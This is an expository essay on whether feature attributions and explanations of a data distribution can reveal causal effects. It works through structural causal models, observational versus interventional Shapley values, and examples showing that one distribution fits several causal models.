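# Do explanations of a data distribution tell us about causes?

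## Distributions, predictive models and causal models

Explainable machine learning methods show how much each input matters to a model's prediction, or to the outcome that the model predicts. Engineers use these methods to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and scientists use them to look for patterns in data that nobody had noticed. A lender could use one to find out which facts about a customer are associated with defaulting on a loan, and might then ask whether the customer would repay if one of those facts changed.

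In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods first and collected payment later, so each order worked like a short loan. They predicted default from ten traces that customers leave by visiting the site and registering, such as the type of device, the time of day and the form of the email address. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, a model built on these traces rated the defaulter as riskier 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau's score. Customers whose email address contained their own name were 30% less likely to default.

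If a customer whose email address is a nickname switched to one with her real name, her risk of default wouldn't necessarily fall by 30%. Berg and colleagues interpret their variables as proxies for income, character and reputation. On that interpretation, the address reflects something about the customer that a new address wouldn't change. The 30% figure can't confirm or rule this out, because it compares people who chose their own addresses rather than people who were assigned them at random.

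*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a car insurer whose model predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which correlate with claims. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the true risk, but choosing another colour may lower only the predicted risk. Similarly, whether a borrower who raises her credit score also becomes more likely to repay depends on the causal relationships between the features and the outcome, according to *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023).

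### Prediction from a distribution

Statisticians describe a population by a probability distribution. The data come from the data-generating distribution, which is the joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y and assigns a probability to every combination of their values. For the furniture shop, it would include the probability that a customer uses an iPhone, arrives through a search advertisement, has her name in her address and defaults.

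A joint distribution determines every conditional probability. Suppose Y is 1 if a customer defaults and 0 if the customer pays. Then P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the share of defaulters among customers whose features have the values x. The conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the same customers, which equals that share because Y is always 0 or 1.

A predictor is a function f that takes the features and returns a guess at the outcome. Its risk is its expected loss over the whole distribution, where the loss measures how bad a single guess is; a common choice is the squared error, (Y − f(X))². To find the function with the lowest risk, one can treat each value of x separately, since f is free to return a different guess for every x. (Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, use this step to derive the optimal rule for yes-or-no predictions.)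 Among cases with X = x, the expected squared error of a guess q is

E[(Y − q)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − q)².

The variance does not depend on q, and the other term is zero exactly when q equals E[Y | X = x], so the conditional expectation is the unique best predictor. Kühne and colleagues point out that it is also the unique minimiser under several other losses, including the log loss that is standard for yes-or-no outcomes.

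The best predictor here is the one with the lowest average error on cases from the same distribution. It includes a feature because the feature carries information about the outcome, for whatever reason. Hardt and Recht give an example with abalone, a marine snail whose shell has a varying number of rings. In their population, the ring-based rule with the fewest errors is to guess "male" for a shell with up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more, though it is still often wrong. The rule gives no reason to think that carving a ninth ring into a male snail's shell would make the snail female.

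In practice nobody knows the distribution. Under the standard assumptions, which Seldin (2026) sets out in *Machine Learning*, a learner receives a sample of pairs (X, Y) drawn independently from an unknown but fixed distribution. It returns a prediction rule, which should have the lowest possible expected loss on new pairs from that distribution. The learner cannot compute this expected loss, so the usual procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, is to pick a family of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks of a given shape, and search it for a member with a low average loss on the sample. The trained model is an estimate of the best predictor.

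The estimate can be wrong because the family contains nothing close to the best predictor, or because the search stops before it finds the best member of the family. If the family is very rich, the function that the learner picks may also have a low error on the sample only by chance. Seldin compares this to a coach who lets each of many archers shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition, even though among enough poor archers one will probably get lucky.

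These are errors of estimation, and statisticians have good tools for reducing them. Better estimation would not answer the lender's question about the email address. Even a lender who knew the data-generating distribution exactly, including P(default | name in address), could only compare groups of customers as they are.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The data-generating process is the set of causal mechanisms in the world that produce the distribution. Machine-learning texts often conflate the process with the distribution. Hardt and Recht, for example, call the assumption of independent draws an assumption about the data generating process, though it concerns only how a sample relates to a distribution. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act, because a distribution describes only how often things occur together, while the process also determines how often they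 would occur together if someone intervened.

Researchers commonly write down a process as a structural causal model. Hardt and Recht suggest thinking of it as a computer program that generates data from random noise, one variable at a time. Formally, the model has variables X₁, …, X_d and one assignment for each:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pᵢ, Uᵢ).

Pᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, the variables in the model that directly cause it. Uᵢ is a noise term for everything else that affects Xᵢ, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Unlike an ordinary equals sign, := means that the right-hand side produces the left. The causal graph of the model has one node per variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. Usually the arrows form no loops, so one can run the program from start to finish, and repeated runs yield exactly one joint distribution.

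An intervention is a change to the program. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves every other assignment unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X without affecting the arrows out of it. *External Validity* (2015) calls the distribution that the altered program generates the post-intervention distribution, to distinguish it from the distribution of the original model.

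Hardt and Recht illustrate the operation with an invented population and three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Exercise: X := 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0.
- Overweight: W := 0 if X = 1; otherwise 1 with probability 1/3.
- Heart disease: H := 0 if X = 1; otherwise 1 with probability 1/3, in a separate draw.

The graph is W ← X → H. Exercise prevents both conditions, and no arrow connects weight with heart disease.

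Half the population does not exercise, and a third of that half develops heart disease, so P(H = 1) = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Because exercise rules out being overweight in this model, overweight people have the same rate of heart disease as people who don't exercise: P(H = 1 | W = 1) = 1/3. Among people who are not overweight, a group that includes everyone who exercises, the rate is 2/15, or about 13%. Being overweight is therefore associated with two and a half times the risk.

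The intervention do(W = 1) replaces the second line of the program with W := 1 and leaves the lines for exercise and heart disease unchanged. Half the population still exercises, and P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 1/6. The probability is also 1/6 under do(W = 0). Changing weight therefore does not affect heart disease in this population, even though weight is an excellent predictor of it.

The two expressions refer to different populations. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) contrasts E[Y | X = x], the expected outcome among units that happen to have X = x, with E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected outcome if someone set X = x for all units. In the example, learning that a person is overweight provides evidence that she does not exercise. Making her overweight by intervention provides no such evidence, because her weight then no longer depends on her exercise.

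Sometimes the two expressions agree. Hardt and Recht rewrite the program so that weight comes first. One person in three is overweight, overweight people take up exercise with probability 1/2, and nobody else exercises. As before, only people who don't exercise get heart disease, with probability 1/3. In this second population, P(H = 1 | W = 1) and P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) are both 1/6, so an analyst who read the conditional probability as the result of an intervention would be right.

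The program justifies that reading. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) notes that the effect of do(x) is a property of the causal model that generates a distribution, not of the distribution itself. This claim needs its own proof. A structural causal model is itself a set of assumptions. Hardt and Recht caution that a causal statement made within a model need not hold in the real world, and that a model's validity may be hard to substantiate.

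### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Three small patterns account for much of the difference between observing and intervening.

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. In the first heart-disease population, exercise is the confounder. It affects both weight and the heart, so weight and heart disease are correlated although neither affects the other. In a real case, hormone replacement therapy seemed to reduce cardiovascular disease, but Hardt and Recht report that the apparent benefit disappeared once researchers had identified socioeconomic status as a confounder. Income may be a confounder in the furniture shop's data. Berg and colleagues found that customers with Apple phones defaulted less than customers with Android phones, and that the difference was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. They interpret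 the phone as a proxy for income. If income affects both the choice of phone and the ability to pay, giving every customer an iPhone would do little to reduce defaults.

An analyst who has measured the confounder can compare people who have the same value of it. Among those who don't exercise, overweight people and others have the same rate of heart disease, 1/3, so being overweight is not associated with heart disease within this group.

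A mediator lies on a causal path from a feature to the outcome. In the second heart-disease population, weight affects exercise and exercise affects the heart, so the same variable, exercise, is now a mediator. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 may be a real example. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and about 35% of the women, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. One explanation is that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In that case, choice of department is a mediator between gender and admission.

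Comparing men and women within each department then removes part of gender's effect on the chance of admission. This is reasonable for studying how committees treated the applications in front of them, but the overall effect of being a woman on an applicant's chances includes its effect on her choice of department. Hardt and Recht add that the figures don't show why women chose as they did, and that some of the less competitive departments may have been unwelcoming.

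A collider is a variable on a path that is caused by both of its neighbours, as in X → Z ← Y. The usual example is hospital admission. Suppose two diseases occur independently, each in one person out of ten, and a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. A patient without the first disease must then have the second, whereas a patient with the first has the second with probability 1/10, the same as in the general population. An analyst who studies only patients will therefore find that each disease seems to protect against the other. This is called Berkson's paradox, and it arises because the analyst has conditioned on the collider, admission, by collecting data only from patients.

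This makes colliders a problem for anyone who hopes to identify causes by controlling for more and more variables. Controlling for a confounder removes an association that is not part of the feature's effect, while controlling for a collider creates one. An analyst cannot tell confounders from colliders by how strongly each correlates with the outcome, because the difference depends on the causal graph.

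### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance to a prediction or an outcome. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) sorts explanation methods by whether they address the data, the model or a particular decision, and lists attribution among the methods for models. Researchers also use it to try to learn about the data.

Many attribution methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 in cooperative game theory. It divides the proceeds of a joint effort among players whose contributions differ in size and overlap. In machine learning, the features are the players. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features, for instance the prediction for one customer when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, v(∅) is a baseline, such as the average default rate.

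To see how the division works, take a customer with two known features, her phone and her income, and suppose that the value function has these values:

| Known features | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| phone only | 8% |
| income only | 6% |
| phone and income | 5% |

Together the features lower the prediction by five percentage points. The phone's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. If the phone comes first, it lowers the prediction by two points, from 10% to 8%. If it comes after income, it lowers the prediction by only one point, from 6% to 5%, because income already provides some of the same information. Neither order is better justified, so the Shapley value takes the average, which is −1.5 points. For income the two contributions are −4 and −3, with an average of −3.5. The scores add up to −5, the whole difference between the baseline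 and the prediction.

With n features there are n! orders of arrival. The Shapley value of feature j is its average contribution over all of them, and grouping the orders by which features arrive before j gives the general formula, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, take as their starting point:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j. The second bracket is what j adds to the features in S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede j: they can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the features that come after j in (n − |S| − 1)!. Because the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, exact computation soon becomes expensive, and most software approximates.

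The Shapley formula takes the value function v as given, but a trained model does not fully define v. A credit model with ten inputs needs all ten values to return a prediction, so v(S) is undefined for a set of three features until someone decides how to handle the other seven. Different choices give different versions of the Shapley value.

Suppose, though, that someone has settled that choice, the data are unlimited, and the computation is exact. What would we learn about causes from an explanation that described the true distribution without error?

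## Explaining a model and explaining the data it learned from

Many feature attributions describe only the trained model, so we need to know which ones describe the data distribution before asking what a true description of it shows about causes. For Shapley values, this depends on how the value function v(S) fills in the features missing from S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the value function is often the most consequential choice in the method.

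### Observational and interventional Shapley values

Let x be the case to explain, x_S its values for the known features, and X_R the remaining features, which are treated as unknown. To compute v(S), one usually runs the model f many times with different values for X_R and averages the outputs, but researchers disagree about where those values should come from.

The observational version takes them from cases that share the known values:

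v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The interventional version takes them from the whole population, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Suppose a lender knows only that a customer has an iPhone. The observational version fills in the missing income from other iPhone owners, who may be richer than average, while the interventional version fills it in from a customer picked at random.

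For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first input and does not use its second. Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is (1, 1). Its prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the two features share one unit of credit.

| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Observational v(S) |
|---|---|---|
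| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. In that case, the interventional version draws x₁ from the whole population, where its mean is 0, while the observational version draws it from cases with x₂ = 1, where its mean is 0.8. The second mean follows because the expected value of one standard normal feature given another is their correlation times the other's value.

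Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives these Shapley values:

- Interventional: φ(1) = ½(1 + 1) = 1 and φ(2) = ½(0 + 0) = 0.
- Observational: φ(1) = ½(1 + 0.2) = 0.6 and φ(2) = ½(0.8 + 0) = 0.4.

So a feature that the model does not use receives 40% of the credit under the observational version and none under the other. If the correlation between the two features is ρ, the unused feature's observational share is ρ/2, so two perfectly correlated features split the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

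### The case for the interventional version

Much of the dispute concerns SHAP, a popular software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Their theory used the observational formula. But conditional averages are hard to compute, so the software assumed independent features and used the interventional formula as an approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, among others, then looked for more accurate approximations of the conditional averages. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum objected that this work made SHAP worse, because the interventional formula was the right one all along.

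One of their arguments uses an example much like the one above, with two yes-or-no features that always have the same value. The observational version gives half the credit to an input that has no influence on the output. Janzing and colleagues note that this is consistent with the Shapley axiom that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, because the axiom applies to v and not to f. In the table above, learning x₂ moves the observational v from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ does contribute to v, but they think users care about f.

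Janzing and colleagues also make a causal argument. They separate the true features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Normally these are equal, but one can imagine setting some of the inputs to chosen values x_S and letting the rest, X_R, vary as they usually do. The average output is then E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the interventional formula. The derivation assumes only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program, so one doesn't need to know how the features influence one another, such as whether income affects the choice of phone.

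The derivation needs so little causal knowledge because its conclusion is only about the program. Janzing and colleagues say that their causal claim is about a technical system of inputs and outputs, and that in the real world the outcome might even cause the features.

The first heart-disease population, in which weight predicts heart disease without affecting it, makes the gap concrete. A model that predicts heart disease from weight alone, and predicts it as well as possible, returns 1/3 for overweight people and 2/15 for everyone else, with an average of 1/6. Changing its input from "not overweight" to "overweight" therefore raises the prediction from 13% to 33%. The interventional Shapley value of weight for an overweight person is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, which is correct as a statement about the model. Making everybody overweight would still not change the rate of heart disease. (The observational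 value is also 1/6, since with a single feature there is nothing else to fill in.)

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, which add less to their case than their arguments do. In one, they repeatedly picked four features from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with the true attribution. The interventional values came closer. But they defined the true attribution as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what the interventional formula gives for a linear model, so a supporter of the observational version would reject that definition.

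The same limit applies to interventions inside a neural network. An engineer can set the activation of a unit, the number that it passes on to later layers, and record how the output changes. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, review attempts to match such units to concepts. They show one unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and report that changing a unit associated with a concept generally does not have the expected effect on the prediction. They mention an exception in networks that generate images, where changes to internal units have gone together with changes to concepts in the picture. Even a perfectly reliable result of this kind would be causal knowledge only about the network. An engineer who sets an activation in a credit model to zero learns how the model computes risk,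 but does not change how likely the borrower is to repay.

### The objection from impossible inputs

The interventional version combines values that may never occur together. In a health model, it could pair a very thin person's waist measurement with an obese person's body mass index. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Frye, Feige and Rowat objected to such "impossible data points", which lie outside the range of real cases.

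In the example with correlation 0.8, the combinations are improbable but not impossible. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the first feature has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value of −1 or lower occurs about once in 740 cases. The interventional version draws such a value about once in six. This does no harm for f = x₁, because we know the function's value at every input. But a flexible model such as a neural network is trained to predict accurately on the data, which puts almost no constraint on its predictions far from the data, so an average over such inputs may consist largely of predictions that nobody has checked.

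In the extreme case, the two features are always equal. Then the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give identical predictions for all inputs that can occur, so no amount of data could show that one is better. At (1, 1), the interventional values of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 for f, and 0 and 1 for g. The observational values are ½ and ½ for both models, because the observational formula averages only over inputs that can occur.

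I think this example explains most of the disagreement.

The difference between f and g doesn't matter to someone who wants to learn about the data, because it cannot appear there. It does matter to someone who has to rely on the program, since f and g would give different predictions if a clerk mistyped one of the two numbers.

The observational version is difficult in practice because it requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones. One of the methods Aas, Jullum and Løland used was to fit a multivariate normal distribution to the data. Freiesleben and colleagues warn that modelling such conditional distributions can be harder than the original prediction problem. A poor estimate brings back the unrealistic inputs the method was supposed to avoid.

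### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argued that the interventional version is "true to the model", the observational version is "true to the data", and the right choice between them depends on the application. They supported this with three analyses, all using linear models.

The first used a US health survey of 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, then included it in the list of features to explain. Its interventional Shapley values were zero. Its observational values were not, because body mass index correlates with the features that the model does use, and the other features received relatively less credit as a result. Chen and colleagues see a use for this: a lender might exclude a sensitive attribute from a model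 that still depends on it through correlated features, and observational values could reveal that. (They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.)

According to the interventional values in this study, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. This accurately describes the coefficients, but doctors would not take it as a reason to raise a patient's blood pressure.

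For the second analysis, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features in two ways, by interventional and by observational Shapley values. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to the population average, one at a time, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default after each change. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

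This result is almost a mathematical necessity. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by the coefficient times the feature's distance from the mean, which is the interventional Shapley value. The observational ranking sometimes places a feature high only because it correlates with an important one, and changing that feature has little effect on the score. The test therefore confirms that interventional values are the better guide to changing a prediction, but it did not measure whether anyone became more likely to repay. The features also included age, which applicants cannot change.

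Only the third analysis seems to bear on causes. Chen and colleagues took gene expression measurements, which record how active each gene is, from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus random noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes twice, once by the average size of their observational Shapley values and once by that of their interventional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 causal genes than a random ordering would, and the observational ranking found more than the interventional one at every point in the list.

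This happens because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, which may include the gene that matters. The interventional version then gives the dropped gene no credit, while the observational version gives it some of the credit for the correlated gene that was kept. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by changing the model to an Elastic Net, which adds a second penalty that spreads weight across correlated genes. Its interventional values recovered more causal genes than the Lasso's did. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

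### Why the gene test worked

Because the response was simulated, the leukaemia data provide much weaker evidence than they seem to that observational Shapley values identify causes.

Chen and colleagues computed the response from the genes, so the response could not have affected any gene's expression. They drew the noise independently, so no unmeasured factor could have influenced both a gene and the response. All 40 causes were among the 1,000 measured genes. Under these conditions, the best predictor of the response is the sum of the 40 genes, the same sum used to generate it. A gene outside the 40 could be associated with the response only if it was correlated with genes among the 40.

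In a real study, none of this is guaranteed. Suppose the stage of the disease, which nobody recorded, raises a gene's expression and separately makes patients respond worse to the drug. The gene then predicts the response, a well-trained model may use it, and both versions of the Shapley value give it credit. But silencing the gene would not improve the response. Or suppose a laboratory measures expression after exposing cells to the drug. Then the response may have changed the expression, even though the expression looks like the cause.

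Even within the simulation, credit for a gene is weak evidence that the gene affects the outcome. In the earlier example of two features with correlation 0.8 and a model that uses only x₁, the observational version gives x₂ 40% of the credit whichever feature the outcome depends on. This is helpful if the outcome really depends on x₂ and the Lasso has picked the wrong feature, but if the outcome depends on x₁, x₂ gets this credit despite having no effect. The ranking is reasonable as a list of genes to test in the laboratory, which is how Chen and colleagues propose to use it. Some Shapley variants are built on a causal graph, but they need the graph as an input.

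### Four questions about one feature

Freiesleben (2022), in the doctoral thesis *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, sorts explanations by asking whether they concern the model or the phenomenon, and whether they concern association or intervention. Applied to body mass index in a model that predicts strokes, one of the thesis's own examples, this gives four different questions:

| | Association | Intervention |
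|---|---|---|
| Model | Do patients with a higher index get a higher predicted risk? | Would the predicted risk change if someone entered a different index? |
| Phenomenon | Do patients with a higher index have more strokes? | Would a patient's risk of stroke change if her index changed? |

Interventional Shapley values help answer the question about entering a different index. Observational values describe associations, including those in the phenomenon if the model is good enough. Neither shows what would happen to the patient. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that many papers on causality in explainable machine learning study effects on the model's prediction, which need not hold in the world.

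They also distinguish two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or against legal and ethical standards, so its behaviour on unrealistic inputs can be interesting. A scientist wants to learn something new from the model, so she has to trust it to some degree. She should therefore audit it first, then look only at those of its properties that correspond to something in the phenomenon she is studying.

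### From a statement about a model to one about the distribution

To get from the trained model to the distribution, Freiesleben and colleagues start with a question about the phenomenon and work towards a method, whereas most users start with whatever plot their software offers. In the paper's example, an imaginary researcher named Laura has real data on pupils in Portuguese schools and wants to know how their mathematics grades, Y, vary with their Portuguese grades, X_p. Formally, her target quantity is E[Y | X_p], the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.

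Laura has trained a neural network on all the available attributes, including age and parents' education. On new pupils its mean squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line through the Portuguese grades. No single weight in the network corresponds to anything about the pupils, so she has to treat the whole network as an estimate of the best predictor m(X) = E[Y | X].

She then has to check that the best predictor, if she had it, would answer her question. It would, by a standard rule of probability:

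E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p].

She can take all pupils with a given Portuguese grade and average the best predictions for them. This requires m and the distribution of the other attributes among those pupils. In practice, she uses her network in place of m and the pupils in her dataset in place of the distribution. Because few pupils share exactly the same grade, she adds copies of each pupil with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, assuming that grades are noisy. The resulting curve is a conditional partial dependence plot.

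An ordinary partial dependence plot instead sets the chosen feature to a value and averages the predictions over the other features as they occur in the whole population, which is the interventional v(S) for a single feature. If f = x₁ and x₁ and x₂ have correlation 0.8, the ordinary plot for x₂ is a flat line at 0, while the conditional plot has slope 0.8. If f is the best predictor, the average outcome rises by 0.8 for each unit of x₂. The flat line correctly shows that the model does not use x₂, but it would mislead anyone who read it as the association between x₂ and the outcome.

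In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) defined the target of a partial dependence plot as the plot obtained by applying the same formula to the best predictor instead of the trained model. This target depends only on the data-generating distribution, despite the word "process" in the title, because the "true" function in their definition is the conditional expectation E[Y | X].

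They did the same for permutation feature importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the cases increases a model's error. An ordinary shuffle breaks the feature's link with both the outcome and the other features. A conditional version keeps the link with the other features, so it measures what the feature adds to the information they already provide.

Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, with x₂ correlated at 0.8 as before and squared error as the loss. Shuffling x₁ freely raises the error of the best predictor by 2. Shuffling it conditionally on x₂ raises the error by only 0.72, because x₂ still contains much of the same information. If x₁ had never been measured, the error of the best prediction from x₂ alone would be higher by 0.36. Under squared error, the conditional figure is always twice this last one, because the shuffled value adds random variation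 of its own. All three figures are correct for the same distribution, so if a report gives only "the importance of x₁", readers can't tell which one it means.

### Model error, sampling error and extrapolation

Molnar and colleagues separate three sources of error in estimating the target. First, the learning algorithm may be biased, so that its models differ systematically from the best predictor. Second, the model varies with the training sample and with random choices during training. Third, the plot or importance score is an average over a finite number of cases.

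Most reported uncertainty covers only the last of these. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that never splits on a certain feature, so the feature's importance in that tree is exactly zero. The tree might split on it if trained on a slightly different sample from the same distribution. Extra test cases would not reveal this, because they would all go through the same tree. Molnar and colleagues therefore propose training the model several times and averaging the results. They also widen the confidence intervals, because training samples drawn from a single dataset overlap, which makes the models look more alike than they should.

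Freiesleben and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty in Laura's curve came from the model. The curve was reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20. Few pupils had grades outside that range, and the intervals there became very wide. Even these intervals rely on the assumption that the learning algorithm gets the best predictor right on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

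Extrapolation is a separate problem. When features depend on each other, shuffling one independently of the others produces combinations that are rare or absent in the data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods give significant weight to the model's predictions for these combinations. More data helps if a combination is rare, but if it never occurs, E[Y | X = x] has no definite value there, so the model's prediction cannot be right or wrong. Molnar and colleagues leave aside whether their targets are sensible when features are strongly dependent. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientific inference requires the conditional versions of these methods.

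### Measuring dependence without a model

To describe the data, one could also leave out the predictive model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, define v(S) as the strength of the statistical dependence between the outcome and the features in S. One of their measures is the distance correlation, which is zero only if the outcome and the features are independent, so it picks up curved relationships that an ordinary correlation can miss.

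They tested it on an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips comes up heads. The two flips together determine the outcome, but neither alone provides any information about it. Every measure computed on one flip at a time was zero. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, predicted the outcome perfectly, but its built-in importance score assigned all the importance to one flip. The Shapley values based on distance correlation were 0.265 for each flip.

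Fryer and colleagues then compare explanations of the data with explanations of a model by computing Shapley values once with the actual outcomes and once with the model's predictions. In a simulation where the effect of one feature depended on two others, a linear model without that interaction overstated the importance of the first feature and understated that of the other two. In data from an older US health survey, a model's predictions depended more on age than actual survival times did and, among women, less on systolic blood pressure. Fryer and colleagues present the survey analysis only as a proof of concept, but the comparison is useful because a gap between the two sets of values is a sign that an explanation of the model would explain the data poorly.

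Removing the model does not make the method any better at identifying causes. Distance correlation is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish a feature that affects the outcome from one that the outcome affects.

Laura faces the same difficulty with her curve. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine her asking whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' mathematics. Pupils with better Portuguese grades also get better mathematics grades. However precisely she measured that association, it might arise because language skills help with mathematics, or because some pupils get more support at home and do better in both subjects. For a question like hers, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend a causal model, which requires data from interventions, strong assumptions that the data cannot test, or both.

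## Why the data distribution does not determine the causes

A short argument with three premises shows why no amount of data like Laura's could have told her whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' mathematics:

1. An explanation of a distribution depends on nothing but the distribution.
2. Different causal models can generate the same distribution.
3. Some of these models disagree about the effects of interventions.

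Suppose two causal models generate the same distribution of grades but predict different effects of tutoring. Any explanation of that distribution is the same under both models, so it can't be evidence for one over the other.

### Three causal models of two variables

An invented example needs only two yes-or-no variables. A is 1 if a customer uses a budgeting app, and B is 1 if she pays her bill on time. Half of all customers use the app, and B has the same value as A with probability 0.8. The joint distribution is:

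| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At least three programs generate this table:

- A causes B: A is a fair coin flip. Then B := A with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 − A. (The app reminds people of their bills.)
- B causes A: B is a fair coin flip. Then A := B with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 − B. (The shop offers the app mainly to customers who have paid on time.)
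- A hidden variable H causes both: H is a fair coin flip that nobody records. Then A := H, and B := H with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 − H. (Careful people install such apps, and they usually pay on time.)

Half of all customers pay on time, and 80% of app users do, so the association E[B | A = 1] − E[B] is 0.3 under every program. Both versions of the Shapley value of A for an app user are also 0.3 if the model is the best predictor of B.

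The programs differ once someone intervenes:

| Program | Association | P(B = 1 given do(A = 1)) | P(A = 1 given do(B = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B causes A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H causes both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A causes B, the intervention do(A = 1) replaces A's coin flip with 1, and B still copies A 80% of the time. If B causes A, the intervention replaces the rule that makes A follow B, and B remains a fair coin flip. If H causes both, changing A doesn't affect B, which still follows H.

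If we knew that customers install the app before their bills are due, we could rule out that B causes A, but not the hidden cause. We could test whether A causes B by assigning the app at random.

### Turning an effect into a hidden common cause

Changing one step turns the program in which A causes B into the program with H. In the original program, a coin flip, which we can call H, sets A, and B usually copies A. If B copies H directly instead, every customer has the same values of A and B as before, but A no longer has any effect.

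*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) does the same with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients develop hypertension. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the others. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

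In the resulting data, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug appears to improve survival because doctors give it mostly to the patients it helps. Bareinboim and colleagues then replace treatment in the equation for survival with the background causes of treatment. The joint distribution of hypertension, treatment and survival stays the same, but the drug now does nothing. The same patient records therefore fit both a drug that is harmful on average and a drug that has no effect.

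A treatment can also have an effect without being associated with the outcome. In another of their examples, half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and recovery is independent of treatment, so an explanation of the distribution gives the treatment no importance. The distribution fits a model in which the treatment has no effect. It also fits a model in which a quarter of the patients would recover only if treated but never get the treatment. In that model, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

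### What the distribution rules out

The distribution does restrict the possible effects. Half the customers already use the app, so setting A to 1 changes nothing for them. Since 80% of them pay on time, they contribute 0.4 to P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)). We can't tell from the data how many of the other half would pay on time if they used the app. If none would, the probability is 0.4, and if all would, it is 0.9.

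By the same reasoning, P(B = 1 | do(A = 0)) lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The app's effect is the difference between the two probabilities, so it could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8. Even someone who knew the distribution perfectly could not tell whether the app helps or harms, but they could rule out a harm of more than 20 percentage points.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

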